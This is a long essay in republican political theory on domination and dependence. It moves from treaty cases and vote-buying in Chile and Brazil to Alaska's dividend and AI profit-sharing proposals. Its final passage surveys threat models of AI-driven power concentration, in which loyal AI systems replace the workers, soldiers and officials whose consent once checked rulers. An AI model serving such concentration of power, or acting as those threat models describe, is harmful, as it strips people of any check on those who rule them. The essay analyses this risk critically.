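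Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him. If one master is hostile and two are kind, the slave depends on both kind masters staying kind. If all three are kind, he still has good reason to keep them happy. Simpson also imagines a Dalit, a member of India's lowest castes, drawing water at a village well that upper castes also use. He could fight off one attacker but not two. Simpson then supposes that all the villagers come to reject caste and the Dalit stops thinking about them. Only their beliefs have changed, and Pettit does not count a powerful person's own beliefs as a check. Simpson concludes that either the people cannot control the state or everyone is dominated by their neighbours, so freedom must depend partly on other people's virtue. Kolodny adds that a people able to restrain the state can harm anyone by ceasing to restrain it.

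Lovett and Pettit (2019) reply in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that people have a power together only if they know they can count on one another and know of a way to act, as the racists in Pettit's café do. Two men who would each like to attack a woman jogging through a park do not dominate her if neither knows about the other, and in a decent society it would be risky for them to ask around. Citizens can resist an abusive government because protesters can expect support and civic groups know how to organize. Lovett and Pettit think the same habits make it hard to mobilize people against one individual.

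In his 2026 paper, Pettit adds a distinction between agents that make plans and teams that follow ready-made ones. A town council can work out what to do about any danger, while the lifeguards it hires have plans for only a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a current. Pettit thinks the people are like the lifeguards. A constitution gives them plans for voting, suing and protesting, but none for persecuting a citizen or ceasing to restrain the state. Similarly, the rules of the road enable drivers to coordinate to avoid collisions, but not to attack cyclists.

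This is a good answer for the jogger, but the Native nations were not individuals picked at random. Voters who wanted Indian land already had a plan, which was to elect politicians who promised it. In 1830 Jackson signed a law to promote removal, and he won re-election in 1832, eight months after the Court ruled for Worcester. His supporters did not need a plan to stop restraining the state. They could also count on one another, as the racists in the café could.

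Pettit could reply that a good constitution would deny the government any such power, so electing Jackson would have achieved nothing. But the people have to uphold the constitution. A rich man's neighbours can check him because their opinion is not his own, but when the stronger party is the majority of the nation, public opinion is largely the majority's own and restrains it more as a conscience would. To that extent Simpson is right that a small minority depends on the virtue of its fellow citizens. However, the majority was seldom united, and the removal law passed the House by only a handful of votes.

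### Who gets to contest

The political theorist John McCormick argues in *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011) that Pettit's republicanism gives ordinary people too little power. They choose among members of the elite at elections, then have to take their objections to courts and expert bodies made up of other members of the elite. McCormick prefers the tribunes of ancient Rome, whom the common people elected and who could veto official acts. For the United States, he proposes a body of 51 citizens, chosen by lot for a year from everyone except the wealthy and the politically powerful. The body could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision.

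The treaty cases support his complaint about courts. The Cherokees needed William Wirt, a former attorney general, to argue for them. In *Lone Wolf*, White quoted an earlier opinion that trusted the government to be just towards "an ignorant and dependent race", and most Kiowas would have found it hard to look a judge in the eye after he wrote this.

McCormick's remedy suits the poor better than it suits Native nations, because the poor are numerous. A draw of 51 citizens would include about one Native American on average. In 1900, it would probably have included several people who hoped to farm on the Kiowas' reservation. The tribune's veto is a better idea if the people it protects can hold it themselves. The Kiowas and Comanches had that kind of veto until the Court ruled that Congress could ignore it.

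### What a court victory needs behind it

The tribes' gains in court are evidence that contestation has value even when the stronger side controls the forum. Oklahoma's officials hated the *McGirt* ruling, but they gave up thousands of criminal cases to federal and tribal prosecutors, and no troops were needed. The Creeks' reservation had survived only because Congress never abolished it. To end it now, Congress would have to pass an explicit law over the tribes' public opposition, and it has not done so.

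Most of the victories, however, have been over states or have held the federal government to its own laws and contracts. The Court has never ruled that Congress may not break a treaty. Tribes also do not always control the cases that decide their rights. In Worcester's case, *McGirt* and *Castro-Huerta*, the parties were a state and a person it had convicted, and the affected tribes could at most advise the Court as outsiders. They were in a position like that of the English wife whose shopkeeper sued for her necessaries, although tribes can now bring their own suits, as the Navajos did.

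Contestation therefore needs someone outside the court with a reason to see its orders carried out. In 1833 that was a president who needed to collect a tariff. In Oklahoma, it is both federal prosecutors and the tribes themselves, which are now large employers with their own police, lawyers and lobbyists. A liberal can fairly say that this makes the tribes much freer than they were in 1903, because Congress is much less likely to act against them. A republican will reply that they still keep their reservations only as long as Congress allows it.

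Canada has reduced this kind of dependence. Its constitution has recognized Aboriginal and treaty rights since 1982, so its Parliament can no longer extinguish them by ordinary law. It can still limit them if it can justify doing so in court. Under that rule, the government would have had to explain the missing signatures to a judge, though it would still have appointed that judge.

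## Poor voters and their patrons in Brazil and Chile

The Kiowas protested to Congress partly because they needed their grazing land to live. People who lose their livelihood come to depend on whoever feeds them, and republican writers long feared this as much as bad laws. They thought that someone who needs a patron's help will use her legal rights as the patron wishes. Researchers can test this claim by comparing how people vote before and after something weakens the patron's hold over them.

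### Bread and the vote

Harrington writes in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) that "he who wants bread is his servant that will feed him", using "wants" to mean "lacks". He bases a theory of government on this dependence. If one man owns about three-quarters of a country's land, the country is an absolute monarchy. If the nobility owns that much, it is a mixed monarchy, and if no small group outweighs the rest, it is a commonwealth. He thinks that a constitution that doesn't match how land is owned cannot last long, so a free state needs a law that fixes how land is divided. He also quotes Francis Bacon's praise of a king who kept farms large enough for a subject to live "in convenient plenty, and no servil condition".

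Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), wanted no citizen to be rich enough to buy another, and none so poor that he had to sell himself. Where there are both very rich and very poor people, he wrote, the rich buy public liberty from the poor. Thomas Jefferson wrote in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785) that "dependence begets subservience and venality", and he trusted farmers because they lived off their own soil instead of having to please customers. In 1776 he had proposed that Virginia give land to every adult who owned less than fifty acres. He did not extend this concern to the people he enslaved, who worked his land.

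Other writers used the same premise to argue against letting dependent people vote. Servants in Harrington's commonwealth are not citizens until they can "live of themselves", and he says this rule needs no proof. Blackstone defended property qualifications by saying that people thought the very poor had no will of their own and would sell their votes. John Adams, the future president, said in 1776 that men without property were too dependent on others to have a will of their own. He warned that any argument for giving them the vote would apply to women too.

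One can accept what these writers say about dependence and still reject their conclusion, since a legislature could give dependent people resources of their own or let them vote in secret. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson 2006), a study of Chilean elections, quotes the economist David Ricardo's 1824 argument for secrecy. Ricardo calls it "the most cruel mockery" to tell a man he may vote for either candidate when voting for one of them would ruin him. Harrington had earlier designed a secret ballot in which voters drop a linen pellet into a box with two sides, so that nobody can see which side they chose. But he gave this protection only to citizens, who were already independent.

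### Landowners and ballot papers in Chile

In the mid-twentieth century, many farm workers in Chile's Central Valley were *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on a landowner's estate. Until 1958 each party printed its own ballot papers, so a worker who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper. Only literate people could register to vote, so owners taught their workers to sign their names, registered them, and went with them to vote. An inquilino was legally free to leave, but he would probably have become a migrant labourer, and most inquilino families seem to have thought they were better off on the estate.

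Baland and Robinson explain how a comparatively good job gave the owner control of the worker's vote. An owner cannot easily see how hard his workers try, so he pays them more than they could earn elsewhere and dismisses them if output is poor. Because the workers don't want to lose these jobs, the owner can also use the threat of dismissal to direct their votes, which he sells to a political party for money or favours.

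Here is a simplified version of their model with invented numbers. A left-wing party would pay 10 for a vote, and a worker who supports the left would want another 5 to vote against it. The right-wing party would therefore have to pay him 15 if he were self-employed. Now suppose that his job is worth 8 more to him than self-employment. If the owner demands his vote, the worker gives up a vote worth 15 to him, so the owner must raise his pay by 7 to keep him. The right-wing party will pay the owner 10 for the vote, so the owner gains 3. If the job were worth only 3 more than self-employment, the owner would have to raise the worker's pay by 12, which is more than the party would pay for the vote, so he would do better not to demand it.

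In this model, an owner can control a worker's vote more cheaply if the worker's job is better than his alternatives, whether the owner offers good terms out of calculation or kindness.

In May 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot paper that listed all the parties. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of the country's 295 municipalities. The right-wing parties' share of the vote fell by 16.2 percentage points in municipalities with relatively few inquilinos and by 30.3 points in those with more. Baland and Robinson attribute the difference of 14.1 points to the landowners' loss of control. In the province of Colchagua, the right's share fell from 70.2 per cent to 22.5 per cent. By 1965 the number of inquilinos in a municipality was no longer reliably linked to the strength of the right.

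Other things changed in those eight years. The Christian Democrats, a new party of the centre, won over many rural voters and took the presidency in 1964. If they appealed especially to inquilinos, some of the 14.1 points would be due to that appeal and not to the secret ballot. The number of registered voters also grew, and Baland and Robinson had to make assumptions about how many of them were inquilinos. Their results are weaker when they allow each province to follow its own trend. But evidence from the land market supports their explanation. *Land and Politics*, a blog post about a follow-up study, reports that the reform lowered land prices by about 26 per cent in areas where inquilinos were common, apparently because buyers had been paying partly for the workers' votes.

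The landowners lost these votes while they still owned their estates, since large-scale land reform came only later in the 1960s. This counts against Harrington's view that political power follows land. Hume objected that a government may last for ages although "the balance of power, and the balance of property do not coincide". He thought this happened mostly where the constitution gave a rich class no share in power. In Chile, by contrast, the landowners had plenty of power, and they lost some of it when they could no longer see how their workers voted.

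On Pettit's account, the secret ballot checked the owner's power. An owner could not punish a vote he could not see, so the law took away his option of interfering with that choice, however much he wanted to. But he could still dismiss workers for anything he could see, such as joining a union or letting a Socialist canvasser into their homes.

### Water tanks in north-east Brazil

Brazil has had fully electronic, secret voting since 2000, but poor voters still depend on politicians. Much of the rural north-east is very dry, and many households have no piped water. Families who run short of water or need medicine often ask a local politician for help, and he expects their support at the next election in return. Political scientists call this exchange clientelism. Voters get around the secrecy of the ballot by showing their support in public. In the 2012 local elections, nearly half the people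 in one survey wore a candidate's sticker or shirt, put a flag or banner on their house, or displayed them at a rally. Because politicians may later neglect people who backed a losing candidate, a flag on the house is a credible sign of how its owner will vote.

Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, tested whether people would rely less on politicians if they had more water of their own. They studied 1,308 households without piped water or a cistern, in 425 clusters of neighbours across 40 municipalities. In January 2012, nine months before the elections, a Brazilian charity began building a free cistern for each participating household in 189 randomly chosen clusters. A cistern collects rain from the roof, holds 16,000 litres and costs about $1,000. Local politicians had no say in who received one. The researchers interviewed the households late in 2012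 and again late in 2013.

In households that were not promised a cistern, 17.7 per cent of people asked a politician for a private benefit in a given year. The offer of a cistern cut this share by 3 percentage points, or about a sixth. Requests for things other than water also fell. Nearly all the change came from people who had talked with a local politician at least once a month before the campaign, whom Bobonis and colleagues treat as likely clients. The share of this group making requests fell by 10.9 points, from 28.5 per cent, with no clear change among everyone else.

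Brazil assigns each voter to a particular voting machine and publishes the results for each one. The researchers asked people which machine they used, then compared 909 machines at 190 polling places in towns where the mayor was seeking re-election. For each additional person in the cistern group using a machine, the mayor received 0.10 fewer votes on it and his challengers received about 0.10 more, which implies that roughly one in ten people in the group switched away from the mayor. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. Its exact size is less certain, because the researchers had to estimate how many relatives and neighbours the cisterns might also have influenced.

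Bobonis and colleagues compare clientelism to insurance to explain why votes changed more than requests did. A vote is like a premium, due at every election, and a request is like a claim, made only when something goes wrong. A family with its own water needs less insurance, so it can stop trading its vote for help.

Bobonis and colleagues also considered other explanations. Mayors might have treated these households differently, but candidates visited both groups about equally often and made them similar offers. People with cisterns might have come to think worse of a mayor who had left a charity to do his job, but their opinions of his honesty and competence did not measurably change. A bigger difficulty was that the federal government unexpectedly expanded its own cistern programme. By late 2013, 65 per cent of the group not promised cisterns had one, against 91 per cent of the group chosen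 to receive one, so the trial probably understates the effect of having a cistern. The researchers say that a replication team confirmed in 2023 that it could reproduce their results.

A liberal could say the mayors added to people's options. A voter could trade her support for water or decline, and the cistern gave her another reason to decline. But on Pettit's view, an offer leaves someone's freedom intact only if she can refuse it, and a family with no other water in a drought can hardly refuse. The change in votes suggests that some people had been supporting the mayor because they needed him. The mayors' goodwill did help people, since politicians granted about half of all requests, but it depended heavily on holding office. In 2013, politicians in office had helped 3.9 per cent of the people in the group without promised cisterns, and those out of office had helped 0.4 per cent.

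### Secrecy, resources and audits

Secret ballots and cisterns protect people in different ways. A ballot law costs little and covers every voter at once, but it hides only one choice and works only as long as voters cannot reveal it. A Chilean inquilino gained nothing by telling his landlord that he had voted Socialist, but a Brazilian client has good reason to advertise her loyalty. A cistern makes a family less reliant on a politician's help, which helps protect it whatever it does, even when he can see it flying a rival's flag. But a cistern costs far more per person and meets only one need. It does not make a family self-sufficient even in water. In 2012 the households with cisterns in the driest municipalities relied on lorries to bring them about 4,000 litres.

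The Brazilian result may have depended on both the cisterns and the secret ballot. A cistern gave people less reason to please the mayor, but if he could have seen their votes, some would probably have stayed loyal in case they needed medicine.

Another approach is to restrain the patron. *Does Combating Corruption Reduce Clientelism?* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2023) studies a Brazilian programme that audits local governments at random. After an audit, politicians gave out fewer campaign handouts and citizens asked for fewer favours. Audits come closest to Pettit's idea of an external control, but they don't relieve a family's shortage of water.

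### An income of one's own

*The Material Conditions of Non-Domination* notes that few republicans still support the old ideal of living independently on one's own land. The American political philosopher John Rawls proposed a "property-owning democracy" in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), taking the idea from the economist James Meade. He wanted to spread capital and education widely from the start, rather than let a small class own nearly everything while the state topped up the incomes of the rest. Others favour a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Karl Widerquist, in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), describes freedom as the power to say no, and argues that people have it only if they can live without serving anyone who owns property.

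Republicans disagree about how much a basic income would do for employees. According to *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control*, Pettit and Frank Lovett think that existing regulations, a free market and a basic income that lets people leave their jobs would be enough to counter an employer's domination. Workplace republicans challenge this. *Freedom, exit and basic income* accepts that a modest payment might not make it much easier to leave a job, but argues that it could still reduce domination without ending it.

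Baland and Robinson's model suggests one reason for doubt. A landowner's threat depends on how much worse off a worker would be without the job. A worker would receive a basic income either way, so it would not reduce the money lost with the job. It would still help, because losing a wage is less frightening for someone who can still eat. A benefit paid only to people without work would reduce the loss directly, but an official would have to decide who qualified, and claimants might have to please him.

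Two studies of cash payments fit this reasoning. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 Americans on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. Those who got the larger payment, which did not depend on whether they worked, were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market and worked a little over an hour less each week. Their jobs were no better, and the study could rule out even small improvements. They seem to have used the money to work slightly less rather than to obtain better terms.

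The other study concerns Dauphin, a small Canadian town where every resident could claim a guaranteed income in the 1970s. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so it was largest for someone without a job. In *The Employer Response to the Guaranteed Annual Income*, David Calnitsky (2020) used an old survey of firms and found signs that the scheme had pushed up the wages they offered. The gap between working and not working was smaller in Dauphin than in the American study. Employers there also could not easily replace a worker who held out for higher pay, because other residents could claim the income too. But with only one such town, some other local change might explain the result.

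### Dependence on the state

The main republican objection to these payments is that they might make poor voters dependent on the state instead of on an employer or a mayor. Harrington anticipated this objection in his sentence about bread, which continues that if a man "feeds a whole people, they are under his empire". Pettit would answer that people can live under a state's power without being dominated if they control the state together. That answer is weaker if the payments keep the government in office, because the voters who are supposed to control it would then be its clients.

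In Uruguay, the economists Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito (2011) compared households just above and just below the cut-off for a monthly cash payment. Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the government then in office to the previous one. The preference outlasted the payments, so it may have reflected gratitude or a good opinion of the government more than fear of losing the money.

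The opposite happened in Uganda. The government chose groups of young people at random from those eligible and gave them one-off grants of about $400 a person to start businesses. Christopher Blattman and colleagues (2018) found that recipients became more likely to campaign and vote for the opposition. Bobonis and colleagues cite the Ugandan study's explanation, that economic independence frees the poor to support opposition candidates, and think the cistern trial may support it. In both Brazil and Uganda people received something that was hard to take back, whereas a household that depends on a monthly payment needs someone to keep paying it.

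## Shares of wealth paid at a government's or a company's discretion

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, whether or not they work. Everyone who qualifies gets the same amount, so the dividend looks like a fair way to share the state's oil wealth. In 2016 the governor halved it, and the courts confirmed that he could. Some philosophers think a fair share is just even if the giver could withdraw it. Others think that people whose share depends on someone's discretion have not yet received justice, however large the share. The disagreement matters in practice because several companies and governments now propose similar payments out of the profits of AI.

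### The formula and the veto

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income would go into a Permanent Fund. According to the Alaska Supreme Court in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the amendment was meant to save for the future and to keep politicians from wasting the large sums of oil money the state was about to receive. The state may invest the fund's principal but cannot spend it unless voters amend the constitution again. The fund's income goes into a reserve account, which the legislature can spend.

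The legislature's first plan, in 1980, would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this denied newcomers the equal protection of the law. Since then the law has set out an equal dividend. Officials take 21 per cent of the total net income from the fund and the reserve over five years, move half of that into a dividend account, and divide the account by the number of eligible residents. Because 21 per cent of five years' income is roughly one average year's income, residents should get about half of what the fund normally earns, and one bad year makes little difference. In 2016 the formula produced an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, which implies about $13 billion of income over the five years.

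The legislature approved that sum in May. In June Governor Bill Walker, facing a fiscal crisis, used his veto to cut it to $695.65 million. The legislature did not override him, which would have taken three-quarters of its members. Each eligible resident received $1,022, about half of what they had expected, so a family of four lost roughly $4,000.

Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators. He argued that the state had to pay the dividend automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto (Anchorage Daily News, 2017). The 1976 amendment sends the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and he thought the dividend formula was such a law. But an older clause forbids the legislature to reserve revenue for a special purpose. The framers of Alaska's constitution had called such reservations "a fiscal evil" because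 they take control of spending away from the officials whom voters hold responsible for it.

The judges ruled that the amendment lifted this ban for money going into the fund but not for income coming out. Legislators seem to have suspected this, because they had voted the money for the dividend every year since 1982. The judges concluded that the dividend, like other state programmes, "must compete for annual legislative funding". According to a legal memo in the Alaska Legislature's records, legislators may therefore appropriate "any amount each year". Wielechowski then urged legislators to put the formula into the constitution, which would also require a public vote.

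### Bad luck or discretion

The veto does not by itself show that the state dominated Alaskans. They had elected Walker, and the veto power let him reduce the sum but not increase it or divert it to his friends. The cut took the same amount from every recipient. Under Pettit's tough-luck test, a resident could reasonably blame her loss on the fall in oil revenue.

She still has two grounds for complaint. First, someone living on $10,000 a year lost about a tenth of her income, while someone earning $200,000 lost half of one per cent. Alaska has no personal income tax, and one that raised the same amount would have spared the poorer resident most of this loss. Second, a majority of legislators had voted to pay the full dividend, but the governor needed the support of only a little over a quarter of them to keep his cut in place. In 1976 Governor Jay Hammond had assured voters that deciding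 how to use the fund's interest was "for the people, not the governor, nor the legislature singly".

Wielechowski's amendment would protect poorer residents, but republicans have reason to hesitate because it would let today's voters bind later ones and make schools compete for whatever the formula left over. A yearly vote keeps the money under the people's control, but it leaves those who rely on the dividend subject to the decisions of a majority that could manage without it.

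Saudi Arabia cut payments to its citizens in the same year, also because oil had become cheap. In September 2016 the government reduced the allowances of state employees, who included most working Saudis. The following April King Salman restored them by decree, and officials said that the budget had improved. Saudis had no elected legislature to lobby and no court that could overrule the king. They could complain, which may have helped, since a monarch has reasons to fear discontent. The Saudi employees did better financially than the Alaskans, whose lawsuit won them nothing.

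### Who has what, and who decides

Someone who judges only by the money will prefer the Saudi outcome. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum comes close to this view. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) she argues that justice requires everyone to have certain basic capabilities, and that a procedure is good if it brings this about. She compares theorists who put procedure first to a cook who assures her guests that the pasta is good by definition, because it came out of the best machine on the market. Other philosophers ask whether shares are equal, or whether everyone has enough. On all these views, justice is a pattern in what people hold, and the giver's motives and powers bear on a separate question, whether his authority is legitimate. Someone who holds such a view can condemn the Saudi monarchy as illegitimate and still think that a particular payment was fair.

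The German philosopher Rainer Forst thinks this separation misses the point of justice. In *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification*, Forst (2014) discusses a favourite example of his colleagues, a mother dividing a cake. They argue about whether the slices should be equal, but seldom ask who made the cake or who gets to play the mother. Forst regards the last question as primary. He holds that people have a basic right to justification, meaning that nobody should have to live under a social or political order that others cannot justify to them. Unlike Pettit, he uses "domination" to mean rule without such justification. On Forst's view, a machine that handed out perfect shares would turn people into "passive recipients of goods – not of justice".

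Forst accepts that handouts do good. If a great Leviathan distributed manna to people in dire need, they would be better off. A dictatorship that secured everyone's basic capabilities might be better, by some standards, than a destitute democracy, but Forst says it would not be more just.

Immanuel Kant raised a different doubt in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), in a passage that Forst quotes. He thought the rich could usually afford to give only because an unjust government had favoured them, and that this favouritism was also why others needed their help. He asked whether such help should be called beneficence at all. Forst takes this as a warning that what justice requires can come to look like generosity.

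Kant's doubt applies to Alaska as well as to kings. In 1971 Congress extinguished the land claims of Alaska Natives in return for about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion, partly to clear the way for an oil pipeline. Native leaders had negotiated for the settlement, but if the price was too low, some of the money that Alaska shares equally among its residents belongs to the Natives.

### One distribution on two islands

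These views are easier to tell apart in an invented example, because real countries differ in too many ways. Suppose two islands have a thousand residents each, and every resident receives $5,000 each January from their island's copper mine. On the first island, the residents own the mine together. The law sets the payment, anyone left out can sue, and residents can change the law by voting. On the second, a prince owns the mine and pays the same amount because he thinks it is right.

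Nussbaum could find the islands equally just if the money does as much for people's lives on each. She could add that the prince may die or change his mind, but that risk concerns only future payments, and it would be negligible if the prince were reliable enough. Suppose the first island votes to halve its payment for a year to repair its harbour, leaving some residents short of money, while the prince pays in full. The prince's island is then more just, judged by its pattern of holdings.

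Forst would prefer the first island in both years, so long as its residents had an equal say and could demand reasons. His case is strongest when something goes wrong. If a clerk on the first island leaves a woman off the list, she can claim her money in court, whereas on the second island she can only plead with the prince. Nussbaum could agree that the prince treats her unjustly by leaving her out, so she has a moral claim under both theories (though not under Hume's), but there is nobody she can bring it to.

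The halved payment is a harder case for Forst. If a fair debate and vote left some residents hungry, the remark about the pasta machine would be apt. Forst can answer that the right to justification gives people a qualified veto over rules they could reasonably reject, and that a hungry resident could reasonably reject this one. That is a good answer, but it brings outcomes back into the theory, because we have to look at what the rule does to her to tell whether her objection is reasonable.

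Kant would ask how the prince got the mine. If his grandfather seized it from the islanders, the $5,000 is partial repayment of a debt and they owe him no gratitude. If the grandfather found copper on an empty island and the other families came later, the payment may be a real gift. The answer changes what the prince owes, but a woman he leaves off his list is equally helpless either way.

Plausibly, the prince's shares can be fair while his position still wrongs the islanders, since he decides for them and answers to nobody. The wrong is more serious the more they need the money. To an islander with a good wage, the prince's power over the $5,000 might matter little more than a friend's power to refuse to lend her a book. If the payment were her whole income, the prince could use it to control what she said and whom she met, as Brazilian mayors could use water.

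### Sharing the gains from AI

Some people in the AI industry expect payments of that second kind to become normal. The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026) quotes a 2025 post in which Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted a "universal high income" that would give everyone the best medical care, food, housing and transport. If machines did most of the work, few people would have a wage to fall back on when the payments stopped, so the payer's discretion would matter far more than Walker's did.

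*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) is the best-known early proposal for sharing such wealth. It asks AI companies to promise in advance to give away a large part of any profits so extreme that only a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to people whom the technology had harmed. The paper argues that American corporate law permits such a promise because its expected cost is small. A company that sees one chance in a thousand of having to give away $100 billion gives up about $100 million in expectation, in return for goodwill, recruits who care about the cause, and less political risk. The proposal's weakness is that a company would sign while it thought a windfall unlikely, but others would have to enforce the clause after the windfall had made the company one of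 the most powerful organizations in the world.

By June 2026, politicians and the companies themselves were proposing broader schemes. TechDefused reports that the AI company Anthropic had tied its policy proposals to the American unemployment rate, then 4.3 per cent. For an "unprecedented" level of unemployment, it proposed lasting measures such as a basic income, a public wealth fund or shared ownership of companies. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public stake in companies like his.

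Sanders then introduced a bill that would give a half stake in the largest American AI companies to the public. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports an estimate that the resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent of it in a year would give everyone in the country about $1,000. An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that hurt the American people.

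The idea has spread abroad. The British MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne 2026). Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has told two ministries to study a fund for Malaysians. His government has not decided who would pay or who would qualify, according to Lowyat.NET's *Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a fund, and mentions large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations" as possible uses. The board may add up to 2 per cent more each time the share price rises by half. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion from its stock-market listing, which would make the first 5 per cent worth $75 billion. Shared among all Americans,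 that would be a single payment of about $220 each, or about $11 a year at the payout rate in Sanders's plan. Nobody could live on this, but a smaller group that received much more might come to depend on the payments.

Musk replied that he recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. That week he also said he intended to give "every kid in America" one share in his company SpaceX, Mint's *Safety net cue* reports.

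| Payment | Who sets the amount? | Who could stop it? | Who could sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | The legislature, each year | The governor, unless three-quarters of legislators override him, or the legislature | Residents, but only for what the state has appropriated |
| Windfall Clause | The company, when it signs | Nobody after signing, if the contract is binding | Whoever the contract entitles to sue |
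| Sanders's fund | Congress and the commission | Congress, by changing the law | People denied a payment that the law grants them |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board | No recipient, until the fund makes a binding commitment |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | Musk | Musk, until he hands them over | The children, but only once they own the shares |

Anthropic's fund gives recipients the weakest position in the table for now, because the company still owns it. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the company's registration statement, under which the board will decide on all distributions until it approves a governance structure, and the fund's shares may be "transferred or donated to a third party, or otherwise sold". A trust and the company's co-founders choose that board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh the public good against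 profit, but Delaware law lets only shareholders with a sizeable stake sue them for failing to do so. The company has promised to publish more about the fund's governance, and it could end its own discretion by giving the shares to independent trustees whom the recipients could sue.

A single SpaceX share would be worth far less than a lifelong income, but a child who owned one would not need Musk's continued goodwill to keep it, as with a cistern in north-east Brazil or a business grant in Uganda. The share could still lose its value, and one vote among billions would give the child no influence over the company.

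A payment under a public law is easier to defend in court, but a government can still withdraw it. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, had paid American Social Security taxes for 19 years when the government deported him in 1956 for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. It also stopped his pension, under a law that Congress had passed in 1954. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that he had no property right in the pension that could prevent this. Alaskans in 2016 all lost the same amount, so nobody could use the cut to punish an opponent. A rule that everyone gets the same amount therefore protects people from being singled out, even when it cannot guarantee the amount. A fund that chooses "specific populations" lacks this protection.

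Kant's question also arises about AI. McNeal notes the complaint that AI companies trained their systems on other people's writing and pictures and kept the profits. If that was unjust, a company that shares its profits is repaying part of a debt, and it should not expect to choose whom it repays. If the companies used the material fairly, the payment is closer to a gift. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that technology companies differ greatly from the industries that usually pay for public wealth funds. Alaska, for example, already owned the oil that paid for its fund, while Sanders would have to take his shares from investors.

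The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation. He also mentions competition from China and the companies' struggle to make a profit. If he is right, a dividend could weaken the public's control over the companies, since voters who received one would lose money whenever a safety rule cut profits. Sanders's commission would have the same conflict of interest, because it would both pay the dividend and decide which company plans to block.

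## AI companies that limit their own power

Slaveholders, landowners and mayors needed something from the people in their power. Slaves could work slowly, American colonists could stop buying British goods, and Brazilian clients could vote for someone else. These threats seldom made anyone free, but they gave the stronger side a reason to be careful. Some writers think AI could remove most of these threats, because a government or company that can replace workers, soldiers and officials with AI systems needs the consent of fewer people. Meanwhile, the companies that build the most capable systems have promised to limit their own conduct.

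### Needing fewer people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the argument its best-known form in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). According to *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, they hold that governments respond to citizens because they need citizens' work and support, and will respond less as AI replaces both.

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how AI could concentrate power in a few hands. Large undertakings have always needed many people, most of whom had to find the work at least tolerable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. A small group with a workforce of AI systems could do as much without having to persuade anybody. Wages might fall while the owners of the systems grew richer. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI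 companies would lose its selfish reason to keep everyone else healthy and content. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if nobody needed the strikers' labour and machines did the fighting.

Stead and Hobbs call this "human redundancy" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They add that rulers and chief executives have always depended on generals, senior officials or boards who could turn against them, and that loyal AI systems could take over these roles too.

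On Pettit's account, the threat of a strike or a mutiny is an external check. But no constitution establishes this check, so it could disappear without a repeal. The Kiowas were already close to having no such check in 1900. The United States wanted their land and had little use for their labour, so they had almost nothing to withhold when Congress broke its treaty with them.

*Position* compares the future to states that live on oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found any. Politicians also court pensioners, few of whom work, because they vote. Kulveit's side therefore has to show that votes would stop counting too. Hadshar suggests that AI could change things too fast for elections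 to keep up, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort the vote. These claims are more speculative than the one about wages.

It is also unclear who would get rich. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls this a hard economic question that depends on conditions in several markets. If many companies sold equally good systems, competition would pass much of the gain to their customers. Hadshar lists this among her doubts, along with the possibilities that AI will be less powerful than expected and that voters and legislators will defend themselves in time. She also considers whether concentrated power might turn out well. Most people could be richer than today's billionaires, a ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to torture dissidents, and the people in charge might be decent. She is not persuaded, but a republican could accept all of these points and still object, because the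 nation would still have a master, even if a kind one.

### Who holds the power

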